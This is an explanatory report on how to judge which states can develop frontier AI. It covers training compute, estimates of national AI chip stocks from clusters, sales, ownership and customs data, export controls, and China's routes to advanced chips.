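# Identifying which states are capable of frontier AI development

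## What it means for a state to be capable of frontier AI

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability that any developer has reached at a given date. Private companies build nearly all of these models, so a state is normally considered capable of frontier AI, or a frontier state, if at least one developer under its jurisdiction trains them. A second-tier state trains substantial models, or has large amounts of the resources needed for training, but has no developer at the frontier. Governments need this distinction to plan for dependence on foreign systems, and drafters of international AI agreements need it to specify whom the agreements bind. The distinction is hard to apply because the frontier keeps moving and because the chips, the data centre and the company behind a single model can belong to three different countries.

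### From chips to a working model

Developers train frontier models in data centres that hold tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, wired together to work on one calculation. During a training run, the chips process a very large amount of text and other data and gradually adjust the model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds. In a further stage, which usually follows, the model attempts tasks and the training software reinforces whatever worked. Analysts measure the size of the whole run by its training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations, counted in FLOP. One FLOP is one addition or multiplication of two numbers.

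Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI, puts the largest training run with a public estimate at about 5×10^26 FLOP, a five followed by 26 zeros. That run produced Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's AI company. Later runs may well have been larger. A short calculation shows what such a number means in chips:

hours of training = FLOP ÷ (number of chips × peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600)

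Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that a developer gets in practice. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes a utilisation of 15 to 35 per cent for the main stage of training and a peak of 9.89×10^14 operations per second for Nvidia's H800 chip, the same peak as the better-known H100. At 35 per cent, a run the size of Grok 4's needs about 400 million chip-hours, which would take five and a half months on 100,000 chips and more than four and a half years on 10,000. Epoch AI sees economic reasons to keep runs under about nine months. Finishing in that time would take about 61,000 chips doing nothing else, and more if utilisation were lower.

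Data centres hold many kinds of chip, so analysts convert them all into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s with the same computing power. Epoch AI's public database, *AI Chip Sales*, does this by dividing each chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's and multiplying by the number of chips. The peak rate of Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times the H100's, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Because this conversion relies on chips' published specifications, it can overstate a chip's practical performance. The H800 has the same peak speed as the H100 but worse memory and slower links to other chips, so Denain and Wu assume a lower utilisation for it.

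The final training run, which produces the released model, accounts for only a small part of a developer's spending on computing for research and development. Before that run, researchers test ideas at smaller scales, generate synthetic training data and train models that are never released. Denain and Wu estimate that final runs took 9.6 per cent of what OpenAI spent on such computing in 2024, roughly $500 million out of $5 billion. For two much smaller Chinese companies, Z.ai and MiniMax, the shares were 12.3 and 22.6 per cent. Chips sit idle more often during experiments than during final runs, so final runs probably account for a larger share of the operations performed than of the spending.

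A frontier developer also needs chips to serve its users. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had access to about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and that it split its computing that year about evenly between research and development and serving customers. SpaceXAI, the smallest of the five leading developers in the same dataset, used about 615,000, which is ten times the number in the calculation above. A state with just enough chips for one large run therefore has far fewer than a frontier developer.

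A country can use a strong model without developing one, because some developers publish their models' trained parameters. Anyone with enough chips can run and adapt these open-weight models. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) gives the example of Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026. Running Kimi K3 well takes chips and good engineers, but it is no evidence that a country could have trained the model.

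### Having done it, being able to do it, and keeping it up

People often conflate three claims about national AI capability: that a state has built a frontier model, that it could build one within a stated time, and that it could keep building them as the frontier advances. Each claim requires different evidence, and one may be true of a state when another is not.

Past achievement is the easiest to check, because published models have test results. But it only shows what a developer could do at the time. A developer that matched the best model of 2024 and then fell behind may have little left beyond its record and perhaps an experienced team.

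Whether a state could build a frontier model depends on its chips, access to new chips, researchers, money, electricity and domestic laboratories. The binding constraint is the shortage that would stop it even if everything else were plentiful. A claim that a state is capable also needs a deadline. "A frontier model within two years" could mean a model as good as today's best or as good as the best two years from now, and the second is much harder to build. *Trends in AI*, by Epoch AI, reports that a one-gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build and that the training compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. If that trend continued, the largest training runs would grow roughly 25-fold in the time a state took to build such a data centre.

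Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines three ways that developers with a tenth of the leaders' computing power might make up the difference. These followers could come up with better ideas, but the leaders have more chips for experiments and can pay more for researchers. They could copy published or leaked ideas, but leaders can copy theirs too, and even a perfect copy needs a new training run of perhaps three months. Or they could use distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. In the essay's assessment, distillation is the most useful of the three and reduces the compute needed perhaps several-fold, which is still probably too little to close a tenfold gap. By the essay's own account, the evidence is thin. Denain and Wu looked for a related sign, lower spending on experiments by followers than by leaders, and found it at MiniMax but not at Z.ai.

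The most demanding claim is that a state can keep up with the frontier. According to Epoch AI's trend figures, the cost of frontier training is rising 3.5-fold a year, so a budget sufficient for one frontier run would cover about a twelfth of one two years later. Woodward and Rogoyski think most states can gain control over how models run on their own soil, over data and over rules of use, but that only a handful can train frontier models at the leaders' pace. That pace could slow, though. The total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter is growing only 2.5-fold a year, and the top developers have grown faster than the market by taking a larger share of it. Epoch AI expects further gains in share to get harder as the share rises.

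### Latent capability

States that could develop a technology but have not are familiar from nuclear strategy. In a lecture at UCLA, the political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann described states with nuclear latency as those that have the technological capacity to make nuclear weapons but have so far decided not to. Japan, the standard example, has many nuclear power plants and fuel-handling facilities, and much of that technology would also be useful in a weapons programme. In *Influence Without Arms*, Fuhrmann names Brazil and Germany alongside Japan.

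The number of latent states depends on how latency is defined. Lodgaard, reviewing the book, reports that it distinguishes partial latency, the ability to produce gram quantities of fissile material in a laboratory, from full latency, the ability to produce enough for at least one bomb. Between 1939 and 2012, thirteen countries reached partial latency and ten reached full latency. The Korea Economic Institute's *How the War in Iran Reshapes South Korea and Japan’s Nuclear Strategy* uses a still stricter definition, which requires a state to have the material, the technology to build a warhead and the means to deliver it.

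Ward-Jackson and McBride (2026), in *How Nuclear Deterrence Can Inform Europe's AI Strategy*, apply this idea to AI. They argue that Europe cannot afford to compete at the frontier but needs a fallback in case it loses access to foreign models. They propose "AI latency", the capacity to build a "good enough" model quickly in a crisis. In peacetime, a group of willing countries would practise distilling and adapting open-weight models, as Singapore's state-backed SEA-LION programme already does. They would pay for shared datasets and computing, retain engineers who know the whole process, and get government offices used to switching between suppliers. They would also agree in advance on what counts as a crisis, such as a sudden export restriction, because a coalition that has to argue about the trigger will respond too late.

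The analogy with nuclear latency is imperfect. A latent nuclear state has a fixed target, since a bomb built to a 1945 design would still be a bomb, but the AI frontier moves every few months, so no state can be latent in the same sense. Ward-Jackson and McBride avoid this problem by not making the frontier the goal. That is reasonable for their purpose, but it means that a state could have AI latency and remain firmly second-tier. They also set no deadline or level of performance, and their entry requirement is loose. For Germany they suggest the Sovereign Tech Agency, whose strength is software maintenance, which is quite different from training models.

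Whether a state can rely on freely available models depends on what it wants to use them for. Epoch AI finds that frontier capabilities are likely to be freely available in less than a year. But Woodward and Rogoyski cite a joint British and American government assessment in which Kimi K3 was worse at hacking than the best closed models. Kimi K3 completed a full attack on a simulated corporate network once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models did so six or seven times. In a separate test of 41 software flaws, it never achieved the most serious kind of break-in, which the best closed models achieved on about twenty. A government could accept that gap for office work, but might not if it wanted to find holes in its own networks before a better-equipped attacker did. Relying on these models also depends on companies continuing to publish strong ones, a commercial decision on which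 Meta and Alibaba, among others, have wavered.

### Where an asset belongs

These counts assume that each chip or company can be assigned to a state, which can be done in three ways. The simplest is by location, and Epoch AI keeps a database that uses customs and production data to estimate where AI chips are. The second is by ownership, which gives a different distribution and is a poor guide to who uses the chips, since OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they rely on and rent the rest from cloud companies. The third is by which state's law can stop the asset from being used.

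Suppose an American cloud company owns a data centre in Norway and rents it to a French developer. The chips are Norwegian if classified by location and American if classified by ownership, but several governments have legal power over their use. Norway can close the site, the United States can order the owner to end the rental, and France can regulate the developer. Classifying chips by location shows which ones a government could physically seize, and classifying them by ownership shows who normally controls them. For a state that wants to know whether it can count on a model in a dispute, the most important factor is which governments have legal power over the chips, their owner and the developer.

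The events of June 2026 showed how far export controls, the rules that require a licence to send certain goods or technology to foreign buyers, can reach. On 12 June the US government issued a directive under these rules. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), it barred every foreign national from the company's two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including foreigners on its own staff in the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Less than two weeks earlier, the company had extended Mythos to governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries (Winter-Levy, *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, 2026). The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and access returned the next day (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). In the same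 period, Washington asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners (Sobhan, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, 2026).

The order's legal basis is open to dispute. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the step unprecedented because the order treated remote use of a model as an export. Three official opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, had concluded that remote access to software was not an export, and Congress was still considering a bill to grant the power to control such access. A customer with employees in Canada sued, but neither the lawsuit nor the doubts about the order's legality helped anyone who lost access that evening. An earlier US rule, from January 2025, would have gone further in one respect. It covered the parameters of certain models that developers train abroad on chips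 made with US technology, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. The Trump administration chose not to enforce it.

### Why anyone needs to draw the line

The June episode made the question practical for states without a frontier developer. Others ask it because they want a treaty. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes a counterpart to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which only states with a certified system for regulating frontier AI could import the most advanced chips. An international agency would certify these systems, and a joint project of the United States and its allies could carry out the frontier training runs.

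The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a few states keep nuclear weapons while the rest forgo them. An AI treaty on the same pattern would have to name which states may continue frontier development and which must give it up. A record of past models would easily identify the first group. The drafters would also need to assess latent capability in the second group, because a state that could build a frontier model within a year would give up far more by signing than one that never could, and would need closer inspection.

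Belfield thinks the nuclear model fits because frontier training depends on large, costly and visible equipment from very few suppliers. Each of the dual-use goods under international nuclear export rules has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, whereas many steps in making AI chips have one to three. Belfield explicitly assumes that more computing power will keep producing better models. If better algorithms reduced the need for computing power, or developers learned to spread a training run across many small sites, control over chips would be a much weaker indicator of who can build a frontier model.

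## Counting the AI chips in each country

Chipmakers seldom disclose exactly how many AI chips they sell, so every figure for a country's compute stock, or AI computing capacity at a given date, is an estimate. Researchers can list the large clusters they know about, calculate total sales from company accounts, assign chips to the companies that own them, or track chips through customs. Epoch AI has used all four methods, and its estimates for China range from just over 5 per cent of the total to 15 per cent. Much of that range comes from differences in what each method counts.

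### Listing known clusters

A cluster is a group of chips wired together so they can work on one job. Epoch AI finds the data centres that house clusters by searching company announcements, news reports, outside databases and social media. It then uses satellite images, permits and company disclosures to estimate each site's power capacity, computing capacity and cost. Adding up the estimates for a country's sites gives a national total.

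The best-known national shares come from an earlier list of individual clusters. In May 2025, according to Epoch AI, the United States had about three-quarters of the computing performance on that list and China had 15 per cent. Germany, Japan and France, once leaders in high-performance computing, had marginal shares. Epoch AI attributes the change largely to the growing dominance of big technology companies, most of them American.

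This is the only one of the four methods that gives an address for each cluster, so it is the most useful for a treaty inspector. However, the list covered only an estimated 10 to 20 per cent of the world's AI supercomputer performance in March 2025. Its compilers thought the overall distribution was still broadly representative, although public reporting was uneven across companies, sectors and types of hardware. Federal Reserve staff (2026) were more careful about China. Their note, which reuses the data up to July 2025, treats the Chinese figures as a lower bound because they include only verified systems and China publishes little about its computing infrastructure. The note also leaves China out of its chart of planned clusters.

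Coverage has improved since then. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that its newer list, of whole data centres, covered 86 sites and an estimated 44 per cent of world AI compute by September 2026. Satellite images help even where companies disclose little. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. But more than half of the world's capacity is still missing from the list, and the missing sites are probably not a random sample, because very large sites in countries with an active press and public permit records are presumably the easiest to find.

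### Working out sales from company accounts

Another way is to ignore location at first and estimate how many chips exist. You, Somala and Edelman (2025), in *AI Chip Sales Documentation*, explain how they do this for five chip designers: Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. For Nvidia and AMD, they start from revenue:

number of chips = revenue from AI chips × the model's share of that revenue ÷ average price

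Each term needs its own estimate. AMD, for example, reports a single revenue figure for its data-centre division, which sells ordinary server processors as well as AI chips. But it disclosed that its AI chips brought in more than $5 billion in 2024 and that one series of them passed $1 billion in the second quarter. The estimators spread the annual total over the four quarters to fit both figures, divide it among chip models using launch dates and known orders, and take prices from press and analyst reports.

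The figures behind Epoch AI's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* include about $430 million worth of AMD's MI300X chips for the first quarter of 2024. At an assumed $12,500 each, that is about 34,400 chips. Each has 1.32 times the H100's peak speed, so they count as about 45,500 H100-equivalents, with a 90 per cent range of about 33,000 to 62,000.

Google does not publish how many of its own AI chips, called TPUs, it buys. It buys them through Broadcom, a chip company that handles the physical design and orders the manufacturing. Broadcom's revenue from AI chips was $12.2 billion in its 2024 financial year, and its managers have said that custom processors make up 65 to 70 per cent of its AI chip revenue, or roughly $8 billion to $8.5 billion. The estimators work out Google's share of that sum and divide it by a price per chip, which they calculate from production costs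 and Broadcom's profit margin.

The Amazon estimate is based on two campuses that serve Anthropic, in Indiana and Mississippi. Together they held about 1.3 million of Amazon's Trainium2 chips in January 2026. Several clues suggest that this was about half of all Trainium2 chips in use, which gives a total of 2.5 million, with a plausible range of 2 to 3 million. The Huawei estimate combines outside analysts' figures, which differ widely.

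Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the resulting world total at roughly 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Not all of these were running, because Nvidia and other suppliers record a sale when they deliver to their immediate customer, often a company that assembles servers, and the chips may take months to reach a data centre and start running. If the delay averages one quarter, about 16 million were in operation at the end of 2025; if it averages two quarters, about 12 million were. A country's share can therefore differ considerably depending on whether the world total counts chips sold or chips in operation.

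A chipmaker's accounts do not show where its chips went, and the place where it books its revenue can be a badly wrong guide. According to a *Financial Times* report summarised in seldon.report's *Nvidia halts chip shipments to south-east Asia* (2026), $104 billion of Nvidia's 2025 revenue went through its subsidiary in Singapore. At the $43,000 that Epoch AI assumes for a B300, one of Nvidia's newest chips that year, that would buy about 2.4 million B300s, equivalent to six million H100s. If all of them were in Singapore, the country would have more computing power than Google owns worldwide.

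### Assigning chips to owners

The next method divides the sales totals among buyers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) does this using company disclosures, capital spending, analysts' estimates and Epoch AI's own work on large data centres. It estimates that Google held about five million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, a quarter of the world total, and that almost four million of these were TPUs. In a later analysis, Epoch AI calculated that Google, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 per cent of the world total, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. The industry calls these five companies hyperscalers because of the size of their data centres.

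Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent, and their share had been falling. Epoch AI gets this figure by counting the chips it infers were sold to companies based in mainland China. Some are easy to assign, because nearly all of the weaker models that Nvidia and AMD designed to comply with US export controls went to Chinese buyers, as did nearly all of Huawei's chips. The figure leaves out smuggled chips and any capacity that Chinese companies rent abroad, and it does not measure ownership by the Chinese state.

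Epoch AI notes that it applies no strict legal or financial test of ownership, and that outside investors or developers own part of some data centres it assigns to a technology company. A more serious problem for comparing states is that a significant minority of the world's chips falls under "Other", which covers every owner except the large American cloud companies, the frontier developers that own their hardware and the Chinese buyers. This category would include a French telecoms company, a Japanese research institute and an Emirati state fund. The ownership data therefore give a reasonable figure for China and a high minimum for the United States, but no figure for most other countries.

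### Following chips through customs

Customs records give absurd national totals if taken at face value, even though nearly every country imports its AI chips. *How Does Semiconductor Trade Work* (2025), by the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank in Washington, covers trade in chips of every kind. It estimates that about a quarter of the world's chips should end up in the United States, yet the country reported only 3 per cent of world chip imports in 2023. Trade records even show it exporting more chips to China and South Korea than it imported from them. AEI gives two main reasons. Many chips enter the country inside phones and computers, and customs officers record the device rather than the chip. Companies also often make a chip in one country and package it (mount it in a protective casing with electrical connections) in another.

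Re-exports also make it harder to tell from import data where chips end up. According to OEC's *AI Infrastructure Trade Flows*, the largest importers of processor chips in 2023 were Hong Kong, China, Singapore and South Korea, which together with other East Asian economies took more than half of imports. A ranking based on these figures would place Hong Kong above the United States, even though Hong Kong re-exports much of what it receives.

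A researcher therefore has to look for servers and other equipment as well as loose chips. In *Trade in AI-Related Products*, Waugh used a language model to sort the most detailed product codes in US trade data by whether the goods go into AI infrastructure. AI-related goods made up 23 per cent of US imports in 2025 and had grown 73 per cent since 2023, while all other imports had grown 3 per cent. Mexico is important both as a source of AI-related imports and as a destination for exports, which would make sense if American companies send components there and get finished servers back.

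Companies in Taiwan package nearly all advanced AI chips, so Epoch AI's chip import database, published in October 2026, uses customs records to work out where those chips end up. It then adds the chips that countries make for themselves. Epoch AI estimates that 72 per cent of the AI compute acquired since 2022 went to the United States and about 10 per cent to China, including China's own production. These figures exclude chips acquired earlier, but the stock has grown so quickly that older chips can make up only a small part of it.

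According to a Taiwanese press report, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), the US share of new compute rose to 78 per cent in the first half of 2026. China's share was about 18 per cent by number of chips but 10 per cent by computing power, because China relies more on weaker chips. In Epoch AI's sales data, an H20, which Nvidia made for the Chinese market, counts as 0.15 of an H100, while a B300 counts as about 2.5. One B300 is therefore worth about 17 H20s, but a plain count of chips would treat them as equal.

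Customs data no longer show which country a chip is in once someone moves it without declaring it properly. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Someone relying on the Malaysian records would count about $3 billion of servers as still in Malaysia.

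### Where the 90 per cent claim comes from

People often repeat that the United States and China hold 90 per cent of the world's AI computing power. A typical example is MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026), a bank newsletter that credits Epoch AI and the Federal Reserve for its figures. It gives the United States 75 per cent of "global frontier AI compute", China 15 per cent, the EU less than 5 per cent and everyone else 5 per cent. The US and Chinese shares match those in the cluster list of May 2025, but that list covered only 10 to 20 per cent of world capacity. The newsletter does not mention this limit and presents shares of the sample as shares of the world total.

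| Estimate | What the percentages are a share of | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster list, May 2025 | Performance of listed clusters | About 75% | 15% |
| Ownership, end of 2025 | Computing power of leading AI chips sold in recent years | 71% (five companies only) | Just over 5% |
| Customs, October 2026 | Compute acquired since 2022 | 72% | About 10% |

The customs shares of the two countries add up to about 82 per cent. That leaves about 18 per cent for the rest of the world, nearly twice the 10 per cent that a combined share of 90 per cent would leave.

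The most likely explanation is uneven coverage. A list of clusters includes only large installations that somebody has reported. It misses chips in smaller installations and in foreign data centres that nobody has written about, though those chips still pass through customs. The bias need not be extreme. If the list included chips in the rest of the world half as often as chips in the United States and China, the rest of the world's true share of 18 per cent would appear as 10 per cent.

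The Federal Reserve's warning about China does not help explain the gap, because adding any missing Chinese clusters to the list would raise China's share above 15 per cent and the combined figure above 90 per cent.

Timing may explain part of the difference for China but probably none of it for the United States. The customs estimate ends more than a year after the cluster list, and China's share was falling, so some of the drop from 15 to 10 per cent may be real. But the American share was rising. If it was 78 per cent in the first half of 2026 and 72 per cent over the whole period, it must have been below 72 per cent before 2026, which is even further from the cluster list's three-quarters.

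Smuggling could account for a few percentage points. Epoch AI's median estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents had reached China illegally by the end of 2025, about 3 per cent of the 20 million sold worldwide. If the customs estimate counts all of these in the countries they passed through, correcting for this brings the combined American and Chinese share to about 85 per cent. The true number of smuggled chips may be higher. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that China has more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips, not far below the 1.9 gigawatts that OpenAI had at the end of 2025. Smuggling also helps to reconcile the two lower figures for China with the customs figure. Adding 660,000 to the roughly one million H100-equivalents that Chinese companies bought officially brings China to about 8 per cent of the world total, which is much closer.

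On this evidence, 82 to 85 per cent is a better figure than 90 for the share of AI chips in the two countries.

### The countries in third place and below

Estimates for other places are much rougher. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a project that writes scenarios for Europe's future, puts Europe's current share at 5 per cent. MUFG's version of the cluster data gives a similar figure of under 5 per cent for the EU. If Europe has 5 per cent and the customs estimate is right, all countries outside the United States, China and Europe together have about 13 per cent. These include Japan, South Korea, India, Canada, the Gulf states and all of south-east Asia.

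A country with 5 per cent of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 would have one million, well below OpenAI's 1.7 million at the time. SpaceXAI had far fewer than OpenAI but still about 3 per cent of the world's supply, so a country with a 3 per cent share would have to give every chip on its territory to a single developer to match it.

Some published rankings put third countries far higher, but comparing them with total chip sales is enough to reject them. A chart on Voronoi (2025), a website for data graphics, ranks the United Arab Emirates second, with more than 23 million H100-equivalents from around 188,000 chips. That exceeds the combined computing power of all AI chips sold worldwide by the end of 2025. The figures also imply that each Emirati chip is as fast as about 120 H100s, while a B300 is as fast as 2.5. They may include data centres that developers have announced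 but not built.

### Location, ownership and use

Counting by company headquarters gives different results from counting by territory for other goods as well as chips. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) divides the AI supply chain into 137 elements and records which countries have a position in each. Companies headquartered in Switzerland are linked to nine positions, but activity in Switzerland accounts for only one. Vietnamese companies are linked to one position, while activity in Vietnam accounts for four.

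The United States has 72 per cent of the world's AI chips on its territory, and five American companies own 71 per cent. The two figures are close partly by coincidence, because the second leaves out other American owners. SpaceXAI's two data centres in Memphis, which had about 550,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, would add nearly three points, and others, such as the cloud company CoreWeave, would add more. American companies therefore seem to own more of the world's AI chips than the United States has on its territory, as expected, since the hyperscalers often build abroad. American companies must own many of the chips in the other countries' 18 per cent.

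Chinese developers may use more chips than China's totals by location or by ownership suggest. A developer in Beijing can train models on servers it rents in Malaysia from a non-Chinese company, but neither total includes those chips.

Only a small share of a country's AI chips may go towards frontier models. Epoch AI tentatively estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI used 10 to 15 per cent of the AI compute in operation, and the five leading developers together used less than half. Google owned about three times as much as OpenAI rented. But about half of Google's capacity goes to its cloud business, whose users include outside customers, and part of the rest runs products such as recommendation systems, so it is unclear whether Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, had more compute than OpenAI. Meta owned about 2.3 million H100-equivalents, and by outside estimates roughly half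 of its capacity in mid-2025 went to choosing posts and advertisements for its users.

Chips can also change users without changing location or owner. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2 from its rival SpaceXAI for up to $15 billion a year. A foreign developer with enough money could in principle sign a similar contract if the US government allowed it, so a state's own stock of chips is neither strictly necessary nor sufficient for a frontier training run.

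### What growth does to a state that stands still

A country's share also goes out of date quickly. Epoch AI estimates that the world's AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022 (90 per cent range 2.7 to 4.1), doubling every seven months. The capacity added each quarter has grown more slowly, about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*.

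Epoch AI estimated both figures from quarterly chip sales, and they differ mainly in the period they cover. The longer period includes 2023, when the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4 set off a rush for Nvidia's new H100 and quarterly additions grew roughly sixfold. If additions keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the total stock will eventually grow at about that rate too. Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but Epoch AI finds that the apparent slowdown is not statistically significant and may only reflect a pause before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

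For a state that buys nothing more, the effect is simple to calculate:

share after t years = present share ÷ (annual growth factor of the world stock)^t

If the world's capacity grows 2.5-fold a year, a state that starts with 5 per cent of it and adds no chips has 2 per cent after one year and 0.8 per cent after two. At 3.3-fold growth, it has 1.5 per cent and then less than 0.5 per cent. To keep its share, it would have to add between 1.5 and 2.3 times its existing stock within a year. Broadcom shipped two million H100-equivalents of Google's TPUs in the third quarter of 2026 alone (Epoch AI's *AI chips*), twice a 5 per cent share of the world's capacity at the end of 2025.

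The state could still train next year whatever it can train today, but for some purposes it would fall further behind than a count of H100-equivalents would show, because newer chips also have better memory and exchange data faster. Epoch AI has a second index that accounts for these improvements for running AI agents, which are models that work through long tasks by themselves. By that index, the world's capacity grew 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for computing power alone.

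A state that wants to raise its share also has to allow for the years it takes to build large data centres. In the more ambitious scenario in Europe 2031, Europe decides in 2026 to aim for 15 per cent of world AI compute by 2031, but most of the extra capacity arrives only in 2030 and 2031. Until then, Europe would need to expand its stock of compute as fast as everyone else just to stay at 5 per cent.

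## How states obtain advanced chips

A state that can't buy more chips loses the ability to train frontier models even faster than its share of the world's computing capacity shrinks. With 100,000 H100s, it could repeat a training run the size of Grok 4's in under six months. But if frontier runs keep growing fivefold a year, matching the leaders' runs a year later would take more than two years on the same chips, about three times the longest run that makes economic sense. A state with fewer chips but a dependable supplier may therefore be closer to frontier capability than one with many chips but no way to get more.

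States have few dependable suppliers of advanced chips. Four of the five main designers of AI chips are American (the fifth is Huawei), and all four rely on the same few manufacturers in Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands and Japan.

### One chip's path through the supply chain

Nvidia's H200 has the same peak speed as the H100 but faster memory. Nvidia designs the H200 in California, using software mostly from American companies. TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, then makes the processor by projecting circuit patterns onto a silicon wafer with extreme ultraviolet light. Only ASML, a Dutch company, builds the machines that do this. Japanese companies supply many of the wafers and light-sensitive chemicals. The H200 also needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that feed data to the processor fast enough to keep it busy. The South Korean companies SK Hynix and Samsung make most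 of the world's supply. TSMC mounts the processor and memory in one package, and server makers build the packages into the machines that go into data centres.

Governments can block chips at several points on this path. The Netherlands licenses exports of ASML's machines and has never let the extreme ultraviolet type go to China. Taiwan and South Korea can restrict what their companies sell abroad. The United States can intervene at nearly every stage, even outside its borders, because its foreign direct product rules extend US export law to goods that foreign companies make with American technology. In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which writes export controls within the US Commerce Department, added more of these rules to make it harder for China and other countries of concern to produce advanced chips. It also restricted exports of some high-bandwidth memory.

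*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes a further control at the factory. A company that makes or packages advanced chips for a designer that lacks US approval must presume that they are restricted data-centre chips, and in November 2026 BIS reduced the ways it can show otherwise. This makes it hard for a Chinese company to have its own AI chip made at TSMC through an intermediary. Finally, the US government can refuse to license the export of a finished chip.

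### Licensed imports

The four ways a state can get AI chips are to import them under licence, buy domestic ones, buy smuggled ones and rent capacity abroad. Chinese companies use all four.

China's main legal import of advanced chips used to be Nvidia's weakened H20. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that China imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s between the chip's launch in 2024 and April 2025, when the US began to require a licence to export it. Those chips had about as much computing power as 220,000 H100s. The US agreed to allow sales again that July, but China then restricted H20 imports.

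In December 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would allow sales of the H200, which McGuire, in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, describes as the most powerful AI chip ever approved for sale to China. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect in January, sets the conditions. Until then, BIS presumed it would deny applications to export such chips to China. It now reviews them case by case if the chip falls below limits on memory bandwidth and total processing performance (TPP). TPP is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. The TPP limit is 21,000, and the H200 and H100 both score about 15,800.

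The exporter must also show that the sale will not delay any American customer's order. Shipments of a product to China may not exceed half of what US customers have received, and an independent American laboratory must test samples before export. The buyer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely. According to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026), the chips also had to pass through the United States so the US government could collect a 25 per cent tariff.

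Li (2026), in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*, reported in July that more buyers had licences for H200s but that deliveries were still negligible, with the US and Chinese governments watching closely. ByteDance and Tencent received their first deliveries in August, under import permits that Beijing also grants case by case. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reported that the US allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside mainland China. That condition is surprising, because the January rule still presumed that licences for Chinese companies' sites abroad would be denied.

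Nvidia then stopped selling licensed AI chips to China. Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed products from the H200's generation in the quarter to 25 October and had no plans to ship more. Nvidia's interim chief executive gave no reason. Betz (2026) notes in *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* that the company still had permission to sell.

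Nvidia did not disclose how many chips this was. At an assumed $30,000 each, $2.4 billion would buy 80,000 chips, compared with 96,000 at $25,000 or 60,000 at $40,000. Since earlier deliveries were negligible, that is probably close to the total so far, and some of the chips may be in data centres outside the mainland. Even so, 80,000 H200s would have more than a third of the computing power of all those H20s for less than a seventh of the money, although the H20 is better at running models than its peak speed suggests.

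### Domestic production

A domestic supplier would free China from needing both governments' licences, but Huawei, the largest, is far behind Nvidia. Epoch AI's *Will Huawei catch up to Nvidia by 2030?* projects that Huawei will make less than 4 per cent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Huawei's most powerful chip, the Ascend 950, has roughly half the performance of the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Under Huawei's published plans, its chips would remain three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030.

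If Nvidia ships 15 million H100-equivalents in 2026, in line with recent growth, Huawei's output could be as high as 4 per cent of that, or 600,000. SpaceXAI used about that many at the end of 2025, but several Chinese developers and many other customers would have to share Huawei's chips.

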